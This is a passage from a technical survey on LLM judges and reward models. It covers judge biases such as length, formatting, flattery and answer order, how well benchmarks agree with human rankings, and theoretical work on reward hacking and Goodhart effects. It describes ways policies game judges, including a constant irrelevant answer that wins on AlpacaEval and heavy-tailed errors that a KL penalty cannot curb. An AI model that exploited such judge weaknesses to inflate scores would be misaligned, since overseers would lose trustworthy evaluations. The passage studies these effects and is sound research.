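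Pooling several judges doesn't always help. For answers that contain advertising, *LLMAdBench* (2026) found that a majority vote of eight LLM judges matched human labels about as well as the best single judge did, and less well than a small open model trained on human preferences. Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. The three judges in *MindTailor* agreed with each other on 82% to 91% of pairs without ties, but they could share the same biases.

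Reward models have their own tests, the best known of which is *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, the reward model must give the highest score to the one good answer among four, so guessing would score 25%. The sixth area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The best reward model in the paper scored 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as an LLM judge, scored 79.5.

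RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a judge can find the correct answer, which is different from predicting what people like. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, turned it into pairs and ran the same judges on a set of human preferences. These are the percentages of correct verdicts:

| Judge | RewardBench 2 as pairs | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 93.1 | 68.7 |
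| GPT-5 (thinking) | 92.6 | 64.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-4B (thinking) | 87.8 | 61.5 |

The large models pick the right answer more than 90% of the time when one answer is objectively better, but only 63% to 70% of the time when the label is a human preference. Much of the difference is probably noise in the human labels, which no judge could predict. But Gemini 3 Pro did worse on the human preference labels than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at predicting human taste.

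### Swapped answers and favoured families

A judge's verdict can also depend on which answer comes first. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o compare 15 models' answers with a baseline's, in both orders. Swapping the answers changed the verdict on 58.3% of the AlpacaEval pairs and 50.7% of the Arena-Hard pairs. A judge choosing at random would change its verdict on 50%, so the order must have affected the AlpacaEval verdicts. The prompt probably made this worse by asking for no reasoning and allowing no ties, which forced GPT-4o to pick a winner even when the answers were equally good.

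Even so, when GPT-4o judged answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with the same method, its ranking of 23 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from human voters. When the judge sees each pair in both orders, a verdict that changes with the order gives each side one win and cancels out, so the ranking depends on the pairs where the judge is consistent.

Favouritism towards a judge's own model family doesn't cancel out in this way. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that launched Arena-Hard, compares GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as judges. The three Claude 3 models scored 11 to 17 points higher when Claude was the judge, and the June 2023 GPT-4 scored 7 points lower. But Yi-34B and Starling-7B, which are unrelated to Claude, gained more than 20 points. LMSYS also found that Claude rarely called an answer "significantly better" and was lenient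 about small errors in code and mathematics. Much of the Claude models' gain could therefore come from leniency towards weaker models rather than self-preference.

Other results point to a real but modest effect:

- With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Li and colleagues found that GPT models ranked slightly higher than in human votes and Claude models lower. Combining its verdicts with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro reduced the bias and raised the Spearman correlation with human rankings from 0.93 to 0.97.
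- Dubois and colleagues compared three judges on AlpacaEval. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5% against GPT-4 Turbo, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7% and Claude 3 Opus 28.2%. All three judges still put the five models tested in the same order, with GPT-4 Turbo first.
- The GPT-4o judge of Liu and colleagues ranked an earlier version of GPT-4o first of 23 models. Human voters had it third.

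Familiarity may explain part of this. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites work that links the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model family wrote it. If so, a model trained on another model's answers could also benefit.

### Correlations at release

The developers of all three benchmarks reported close agreement with Chatbot Arena's rankings, but they used different sets of models and different measures.

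Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval 2 with Chatbot Arena on the 38 models that appear in both. The Spearman correlation with Arena ratings was 0.94 for the raw win rate and 0.98 for the length-controlled win rate. The improvement had a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

For WildBench, Lin and colleagues compared benchmark scores for 14 models with Arena ratings from hard English prompts. They used Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, not just whether they rank the models in the same order. The well-known figure of 0.98 for WB-Reward covers only the top six models. On the same six, WB-Score had 0.96, Arena-Hard 0.91 and length-controlled AlpacaEval 0.89. With so few models, the 95% interval around Arena-Hard's 0.91 runs from about 0.4 to 0.99, by a standard approximation. On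 all 14 models, length-controlled AlpacaEval (0.95) was ahead of Arena-Hard (0.93).

Li and colleagues argue that correlation alone isn't enough, because it ignores how certain each score is. They added two measures for Arena-Hard, which they computed on 20 models, or 190 pairs of models:

- Separability is the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap.
- Agreement with confidence looks at the pairs that Chatbot Arena can separate. A pair counts +1 if the benchmark also separates it and gives the same order, −1 if it gives the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate the two models. With 95 matches, one reversal and four undecided pairs out of 100, the agreement is 94%.

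Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of model pairs and had 90.9% agreement, compared with 83.2% and 82.5% for length-controlled AlpacaEval. MT-Bench shows why these measures are useful in addition to correlation. Its Spearman correlation was 0.90, but it separated only 22.6% of the pairs, so most of its ranking was within the margin of error. Arena-Hard's headline figure of 98.6% applies only with style control on both the benchmark and the human votes.

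### The 2025 recalculation

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 23 models and the Chatbot Arena rankings of April 2025. All the figures in this table are Spearman correlations, and the Arena-Hard scores are without style control:

| Calculation | Models | Human ranking | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | 38 | Overall | 0.94 | 0.98 | – |
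| Lin and colleagues | 14 | Hard English prompts | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.965 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | English | – | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Li and colleagues | 20 | Hard English prompts, style-controlled | – | 0.881 | 0.949 |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 | Without style control | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.936 |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 | Style-controlled | 0.761 | 0.746 | 0.905 |

Arena-Hard's agreement with human rankings stayed fairly high in later comparisons, but AlpacaEval's fell. Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with human rankings in the original study, but in the three later comparisons that include both versions, the raw win rate matches those rankings slightly better. A closer match with human votes is therefore no longer a good reason to use length control, though it may still be worth having because it makes the score harder to inflate.

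Liu and colleagues suggest the correlations fell because their models were stronger and therefore harder to tell apart. Their published scores support this. Among the 12 models that voters ranked highest, the correlation works out at about 0.34 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.62 for Arena-Hard, compared with about 0.71 and 0.89 among the other 11. Correlations tend to shrink when models are closer together, but the two groups cover similar ranges of Arena ranks. AlpacaEval's judge dates from 2023 and may be too weak to compare the better models.

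The choice of human ranking explains a smaller part of the drop. Without style control in the human ranking, length-controlled AlpacaEval reaches 0.815, still far below 0.98. Some developers may also have tuned their models to AlpacaEval by 2025, but the data can't confirm this or rule it out because they don't show how each company trained its models. The largest errors follow no obvious pattern. Gemini 1.5 Flash ranks first on length-controlled AlpacaEval and ninth in the human ranking, while Llama 3.1 405B ranks 13th on length-controlled AlpacaEval and fifth in the human ranking.

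The most surprising result is for IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model follows exact instructions, many of them about format. It doesn't judge quality, yet its correlation with the style-controlled human ranking was 0.919, higher than that of any of the three scores in the table. Stronger models do better at nearly everything, so almost any reasonable test puts a wide range of models in roughly the right order. This probably explains the high correlation, since people presumably don't vote mainly on whether a model obeys formatting rules.

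AlignEval, a benchmark from Liu and colleagues, scores a model on how well it judges, not on its own answers. The model judges 2,671 pairs, and its score is how often it agrees with GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The resulting ranking has a correlation with human rankings of 0.86 using GPT-4o's labels and 0.89 using Claude's. Averaging it with the IFEval ranking raises the correlation to 0.95 in both cases. The researchers point out that training a model to judge could raise its score without improving its answers.

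### Why a high correlation doesn't cover trained models

The same problem applies to benchmarks that do grade answers. Suppose a judge's score is the quality of a model's answers plus a bonus for formatting, and that the first five models below are ordinary ones:

| Model | Quality | Formatting bonus | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 4 | 84 |
| B | 65 | 3 | 68 |
| C | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| D | 35 | 2 | 37 |
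| E | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| C after training on the judge | 48 | 25 | 73 |

The judge ranks models A to E perfectly. Their quality varies by 60 points and the bonus by only 3, so the bonus can't change the order. Training then raises C's bonus by 20 points and lowers its quality by 2. C moves past B on the judge's score, although its answers are slightly worse than before. The correlation was perfect for the original five models, but nobody had pushed up the bonus in any of them.

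A correlation over many models can also hide a large error in one model's rank. If a benchmark puts one of 38 models 13 places too high and orders the rest correctly, the Spearman correlation is still 0.98, the same as for length-controlled AlpacaEval.

Models of this kind are also likely to be missing from the calculation, which only covers models with enough human votes. Lin and colleagues list no Chatbot Arena rating for the small SimPO-trained Llama 3 that beat a much larger one on AlpacaEval 2, so their correlations don't include it. Its length-controlled win rate of 44.7% is even higher than the 39.2% that Liu and colleagues list for Llama 3.1 405B, a newer model about 50 times its size.

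### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, as measured by RewardBench 2, predicts its best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers from one model, on tests that included mathematics, coding and AlpacaEval 2. The Pearson correlation between the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores and these results was 0.87.

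A reward model's score predicts much less about training. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, the lowest-scoring ones produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy because their base model or training prompts differed from the policy's. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top-ranked reward model.

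Other studies also find that reward models' benchmark scores are only weakly related to results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench were associated with worse results after RLHF. Scores on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, have a Spearman correlation of only 0.37 with PPO results, and the two other benchmarks tested in the paper had lower correlations.

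Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model to stand in for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in quality stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Part of the reason is that accuracy counts all errors equally, while training doesn't:

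- An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect, because training rarely encounters it.
- If a bad answer gets too high a score but is still below the policy's average, training makes it less likely anyway.
- Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even help. In one simulation, the best answer was worth 1, a more common one 0.8 and all the others −1. With correct scores, the policy first settled on the common answer and got stuck there for a long time. When the common answer was wrongly scored −1, the policy went straight to the best one.
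- The errors that do the most damage are high scores for bad answers that the policy is likely to write.

Shang and colleagues devised a version of accuracy that ignores some of the harmless errors. It usually predicted training results better, but its correlations with those results were still weak.

Lai and colleagues found that two judges with similar accuracy can produce very different results when used for training. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, scored within one point of each other on three sets of preference pairs. The researchers then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

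When RRM-32B gave the right verdict on the human preference set, its reasons failed to match a reference explanation 62% of the time, compared with 37% for Qwen3-14B. Wrong reasons can affect training even when the verdict is correct. In an example from the paper, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better reply is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the judge picks it because of the bullet points. Training a policy on such verdicts encourages bullet points more than kindness.

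Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.38 with the quality of the resulting policy. The correlation rose to 0.92 when they counted a correct verdict only if the judge's reasons matched a reference explanation. The comparison covers only a handful of judges, several of which the team trained itself, and Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and checked the matches. A training experiment gives some further support. The team trained two 14-billion-parameter judges from the same starting model, rewarding one for correct verdicts alone and the other only when its reasons matched too. The policy trained with the first judge averaged 59.4 on eight benchmarks, and the policy trained with the second averaged 61.7. The second policy did better on WildBench and Arena-Hard, which use LLM judges, and also on three mathematics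 and science tests with known answers.

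## Tests that change the answer and leave the model alone

A more direct way to find out what a judge rewards is to edit an answer and see whether the verdict changes. For example, a tester could write a week's dinner plan once in plain paragraphs and once with headings and bullet points, keeping the same recipes and prices. If a judge prefers the formatted version in 80 of 100 such pairs, the formatting must be the reason, because nothing else differs.

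Ordinary answers show less clearly whether a feature such as length sways the judge. If longer answers win more often on a benchmark, length may have swayed the judge, but the better models may also write more, or long answers may contain more lists and technical terms. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) say they tested edited pairs because ordinary answers mix these features. The AlpacaEval verbosity test only partly solves this problem, since it keeps the model the same but lets it write a new answer with different content.

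Keeping the content fixed is hard. Researchers usually have a language model do the editing, and it may also correct a mistake or change the tone. *RATE* (2024) addresses this by adding the feature in one rewrite, removing it again in a second, and having the judge compare the two rewrites. Since the same model writes both, its habits should mostly cancel out. The two texts can still differ in content, though. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer says that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, a figure of 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol, so it also has more information and more jargon.

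Some tests are set up so that only one verdict can be right. *BabelJudge* (2026) appends repeated sentences to an answer, which makes it longer and strictly worse. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) rewrites wrong answers in the voice of a confident expert, or lays out a flawed maths solution like a textbook page without fixing the error. When the choice is a matter of taste, the judge has to be compared with people. A judge that picks the bulleted version of a dinner plan 80% of the time is biased if people pick it half the time, but not if they pick it as often as the judge does.

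These tests show what a judge would reward, but they don't show what a policy will learn, because the policy may never write the kind of text that the rewriter produced, or may find another weakness that is easier to exploit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a fix to the judge that removes a bias from one that pushes the policy towards a different bias, even if the true quality of every answer is known. In their example, a length penalty made a policy's answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

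### Style and correctness in Arena-Hard verdicts

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed Arena-Hard's prompt so that the judge gave a separate verdict on each of five criteria before its overall verdict. They used four judges and a set of models that were mostly versions of Llama 3 8B with different training. These are the average correlations between each criterion and the overall score:

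| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

For every judge, ranking the models by style gave exactly the same order as ranking them by overall score. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because each judge wrote all its verdicts in one reply and may have formed an overall impression, then graded style to match. A factor analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments in the same paper found that correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one common factor, which suggests that GPT-4o barely told them apart.

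The prompt's definition of style also included varied, conversational writing, with marks off for unnecessary lists, generic introductions and pat summaries. Yet the model with the best overall score, and so the best style score, wrote answers like the one in the appendix, which opens with "What a fantastic idea!" and consists largely of headings and lists. The judges either didn't apply the definition of style or gave more weight to their general impression.

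The researchers then altered this model's answers and measured how much of its Arena-Hard score it lost, with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

| Change to every answer | Share of score lost |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, limited vocabulary | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The 13% is the most worrying figure. In one case, the team changed advice to format extracted data consistently into advice to format it inconsistently. A judge can easily miss one wrong sentence in a long answer, and GPT-4o mini is a small model, used here without Arena-Hard's usual step of having the judge write its own answer first. It may therefore have missed the errors rather than noticed and forgiven them. Either way, a model that makes such errors loses little on the benchmark.

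The 63% is harder to interpret because the compression also removed content. The rewriter had instructions to cut helpful tips and commentary, which some users would miss. Superficial additions don't always help either. The team tried two ways of adding real references to another model's answers. Both cut the score almost in half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

Feuer and colleagues also compared judge scores with tests that have known answers. They combined existing tests of world knowledge (including maths and coding), instruction following and safety into a collection called SOS-Bench. They then took models that had been fine-tuned on three different datasets and trained each one further with DPO. Each cell gives the score before and after DPO:

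| First dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The Arena-Hard score nearly tripled for the first model and more than doubled for the second. World knowledge fell slightly in all three, and the changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. The only large gain outside Arena-Hard was in safety for the Magpie model. (Another table in the paper gives different figures for UltraChat: 4.4 on Arena-Hard before DPO, and 46.8 for safety after it.)

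So a large rise in a judge's score doesn't imply a similar rise in knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The answers may still be clearer or better organised, which these tests mostly don't measure. Human votes also differ from the results of such tests. Among eight leading models, scores on HELM, a large collection of tests with known answers, had a correlation of 0.40 with Arena-Hard, which uses a model as the judge, and 0.68 with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes.

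### Longer answers that say more

The obvious objection to calling a preference for length a bias is that a longer answer often tells the user more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, build this into their account of win rates. They assume that the quality a judge sees in an answer is the sum of two parts:

- Desirability covers qualities such as correctness, consistency and a lack of toxicity, which don't depend on length.
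- Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure with conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length.

To test desirability, researchers changed GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the AlpacaEval instructions while keeping information mass about the same, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare them with its normal answers. Pasting the same answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and its win rate fell below the 50% expected for an unchanged answer. Answers that were illogical, contradictory, toxic or full of unrelated details also lost, while answers written to be logical or relevant won. Judges can still be fooled by text with no useful content. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) found that giving the same irrelevant answer to every question can achieve high win rates on automatic benchmarks, including 76.8% after length control on AlpacaEval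 2.

To test information mass, Hu and colleagues asked for concise or detailed answers without asking for any change in desirability. A third prompt asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical. They also collected human votes, and repeated the comparison against baseline answers of about the same length as the model's. These are the win rates in percent:

| Answers requested | Usual baseline: judge | Usual baseline: people | Length-controlled | Same-length baseline: judge | Same-length baseline: people |
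|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0 | 10.8 | 35.2 | 28.4 | 29.6 |
| Detailed | 65.8 | 61.6 | 54.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 66.7 | 49.4 | 57.8 | 58.9 |

People chose the detailed answers nearly as often as the judge did, and the concise ones even less often. This supports the objection, at least for extra length with extra content. But people's preference for the detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0% when the baseline's answers were equally long, so about half of the advantage came from length.

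Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled win rate because it differs so much from the human votes against the usual baseline. That comparison is a little unfair, because the rate is meant to estimate the result at equal length. Compared with human votes at equal length, it is off by about six points for the concise answers, two for the detailed ones and nearly ten for the third set. The adjustment therefore works reasonably well when answers only add detail, but it lowers the win rate too much when the longer answers are also better in other ways.

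The theory is less convincing than the data. It defines desirability as the probability that the judge accepts an answer, which is close to what it is supposed to explain. It also assumes that its two parts add together, and the experiments are consistent with this but don't prove it. Entropy doesn't measure whether information is useful, so adding the history of lentils to a dinner plan increases its information mass without making the plan better.

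### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

To find out whether judges reward length that adds little, one has to lengthen an answer without deliberately adding anything else, and ask people about the same pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length and four other features, using the double-rewrite method. They made 100 pairs for each feature, with GPT-4o as the writer, and three people judged each pair. The table compares people with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data:

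| Feature added | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists and similar structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Far less often |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |

People chose the longer answer only a third of the time, whereas in the earlier study by Hu and colleagues they preferred the detailed answers. The two results are consistent if people like extra information but dislike extra words. The reward models gave higher scores for both. Similarly, all ten reward models that Hu and colleagues tested gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise ones the lowest.

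The researchers also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did, and overvalued length and vagueness.

The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but their choices differed from the human majority's on 40.6% of the individual pairs. For structure, the figure was only 12.6%, so their choices mostly matched people's.

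The human rates are rough because only about 90 pairs per feature remained after the team removed ties and split votes, which gives a margin of error of up to ten points. The gaps for length and jargon are still too large for sampling error to explain. For vagueness, the researchers judged the pairs themselves because the questions were about language-processing research.

Some of these preferences probably come from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the reward models' data, annotators picked the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one answer was structured, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. A reward model trained on such data can turn these weak preferences into strong ones.

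Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the models by adding training pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to include the unwanted feature. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together cut the preference for longer answers from 60.1% to 45.2%, for jargon from 47.5% to about 23%, and for vagueness from about 61% to 38.5%, with almost no loss on RewardBench. When the team corrected length alone, disagreement with people on individual pairs fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error. For structure and flattery, where the models hadn't favoured the feature more than people did, disagreement rose slightly.

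### Which biases have shrunk

Tests from 2026 give a mixed picture. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five LLM judges on pairs that should end in a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the version with the feature, minus the share on which it prefers the other version. Zero therefore means no preference:

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Padded over original |
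|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The padded answers were nearly three times as long as the originals but were meant to contain no new facts. Three judges still preferred them. Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the originals, though with 50 pairs, −0.12 is a difference of only six. When Soumik cut a thorough answer to about 40% of its length, all five judges preferred the full version at least 88% of the time, so the judges that didn't prefer the padded answers weren't simply favouring short ones.

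Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reach a more optimistic conclusion about length. They tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of answers from MT-Bench. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011. But the answers had not been edited, and the judges included the three that preferred padding in Soumik's test. One of those three, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.0025. The correlations are also suspiciously small. For 18 of the 21 judges they are below 0.005, which is less than chance would typically produce with about 2,400 pairs, so the measure may be missing something.

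The effect of answer order has shrunk in some judges. When Soumik showed the five judges two identical answers, none favoured either position by more than 0.04. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect for Claude Opus 4.6, but the first answer's share of wins was 8 points away from 50% for GPT-5.4 and 19 points away for Qwen3 8B. It was 12.5 points away for Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though that model had shown little preference between identical answers.

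The preference for markdown was the largest bias in four of Soumik's five judges, or close to it for Llama. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias, for example from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude, but didn't remove it. It is less clear whether judges favor formatting more than people do. Soumik's two annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on 30 pairs, while four of the judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. But in the larger study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people chose structured answers nearly 90% of the time. The gap between the two human results could come from the questions, the kind of formatting or the people. All five of Soumik's judges date from May 2025 or earlier, so the newest judges may behave differently.

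In reward models, the length bias has sometimes reversed. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) paired wrong answers to school maths problems with correct ones that were either normal length (171 words on average) or padded to 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was normal length, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to choose the wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

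All five reward models in this study also favoured confident answers. When a correct answer began by admitting uncertainty, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average, and when both answers were wrong, they gave the higher score to the one that didn't hedge. Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal state. This worked much less well on flattery and on the bias towards the writing styles of particular language models.

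## What theory and simulated judges predict

Tests on edited answers can show that a judge rewards a feature, but not how far a policy can raise the judge's score before its answers get worse. That limit is easier to study when the true quality of every answer is known. Theoretical models define true quality with an equation, and simulations use a large reward model's score as the true quality.

### When errors are independent and normal

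Suppose the quality of a model's dinner plans is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score for each plan is the plan's quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The judge scores 16 plans and keeps the highest-scoring one.

The scores have a variance of 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winning plan's score 2.5 points above average. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so on average each accounts for half of that gain, and the winning plan is 1.25 points better than an average one.

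Now let the error have three times the variance of quality. One can treat it as three independent errors, each as variable as quality, so quality is one of four equal parts and gets a quarter of the gain. The score rises by 3.5 points and quality by 0.9. In general:

gain in quality = gain in score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

These are the gains for different numbers of samples:

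| n | KL divergence, at most | Equal variance: score | Equal variance: quality | Triple error variance: score | Triple error variance: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 2.06 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 3.53 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 6.48 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 7.70 | 1.93 |

The KL divergence comes from the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, each answer is given a rank u among the starting model's answers, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Without selection, every value of u is equally likely. Keeping the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average log of this factor over the selected answers, which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/n, which gives the formula. This calculation assumes that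 no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound in general. For example, a model that always writes the same answer has a KL divergence of zero at any n.

Quality rises in every row of the table, however noisy the judge is. The gain grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so improvement slows down, and the gap between score and quality keeps widening. Nothing in this model can make the answers worse, so a fall in quality requires a different kind of error.

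### Errors that depend on quality

Suppose instead that the judge scores ordinary dinner plans perfectly, but 1 plan in 500 is so full of headings that it outscores every ordinary plan, although it is two standard deviations worse than average. The best of n samples then has this average quality:

| n | Chance that the samples include an overformatted plan | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
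| 4 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 16 | 3% | 1.6 |
| 64 | 12% | 1.8 |
| 256 | 40% | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 86% | −1.3 |

The bad plans are rare enough that the judge mostly chooses well at small n, but at large n at least one nearly always appears and the judge picks it. The judge still judges 99.8% of plans correctly, so its accuracy on an ordinary test set would look excellent.

Gao and colleagues use length to show how such errors can arise. If longer answers are always better in the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better and apply this to answers far longer than any in that data. They report that in other experiments, their optimised policies produced very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

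The shape of the curve also depends on which answers the proxy misjudges. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with a handful of possible answers. When the proxy overrated rare, bad answers, the true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 as the KL penalty weakened, then fell to 0.40. When the proxy instead overrated an answer that was already common, the true reward fell from the start.

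*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways quality can change as n grows in best-of-n: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper compares the rise and fall to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Its main theorem, titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", concludes that the quality curve turns at most once, which leaves room for a steady rise, although later work cites it as proof that quality must eventually decline. Even the conclusion of at most one turn needs a condition missing from the theorem, because the curve can turn several times if true quality goes up and down several times as the proxy score increases.

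Khalaf and colleagues also give a method for finding the best n, but it needs the true scores of some answers. A gentler form of selection picks among the n answers at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) shows that with an imperfect reward model, this method works best somewhere between giving every answer equal odds and always taking the top-scoring one.

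Errors among the highest-scoring answers do the most harm. The highest-scoring of 16 samples comes from the top 10% of scores 81% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 64 almost always does. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) calculated what happens when a proxy ranks only some answers correctly. When the proxy ranked the top 10% correctly and misgraded the rest, the win rate quickly approached the ideal curve as the KL divergence grew. When the errors were at the top, the results looked acceptable at first and then collapsed.

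In reinforcement learning, a scoring error can also slow training without lowering quality. Shang and colleagues prove that this can happen when a bad answer scores above the policy's current average, even if it scores well below the best answer. The policy may then move towards the bad answer and get stuck there for a while.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

An error that is independent of quality can still cause trouble if it is heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so if two people together own a billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Similarly, an extreme score probably comes from one extreme error, and the answer's quality is likely to be ordinary. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, selecting for ever higher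 scores eventually returns quality to its starting level. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

They also prove that a KL penalty can't rule this out. A policy can behave like the starting model nearly all the time and very occasionally write an answer whose score is far too high. Suppose the scoring errors follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed curve. If one answer in 100,000 is overrated by more than a million points, the policy's average score rises by 15 points at a KL divergence of only 0.0003. With normal errors of the same variance, the same gain would require a KL divergence of 37.5. The other 99,999 answers are the same as before, so the user gets almost no benefit from the higher score.

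When errors are light-tailed, limiting the KL divergence also limits how much score the policy can gain from them. If the errors are also independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, loosening the KL penalty raises quality without limit.

Independence is a strong condition, and Kwa and colleagues show that a natural weaker one fails. Their example is a judge whose errors average zero at every level of quality. It scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of average quality, its errors have a standard deviation of 2, twice that of quality itself. Among the highest scores, lucky middling answers then outnumber good ones. Under ever stronger selection, average quality therefore approaches the top of the middling range instead of rising without limit. (The paper puts the limit at average quality, but its own example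 gives one standard deviation above that.)

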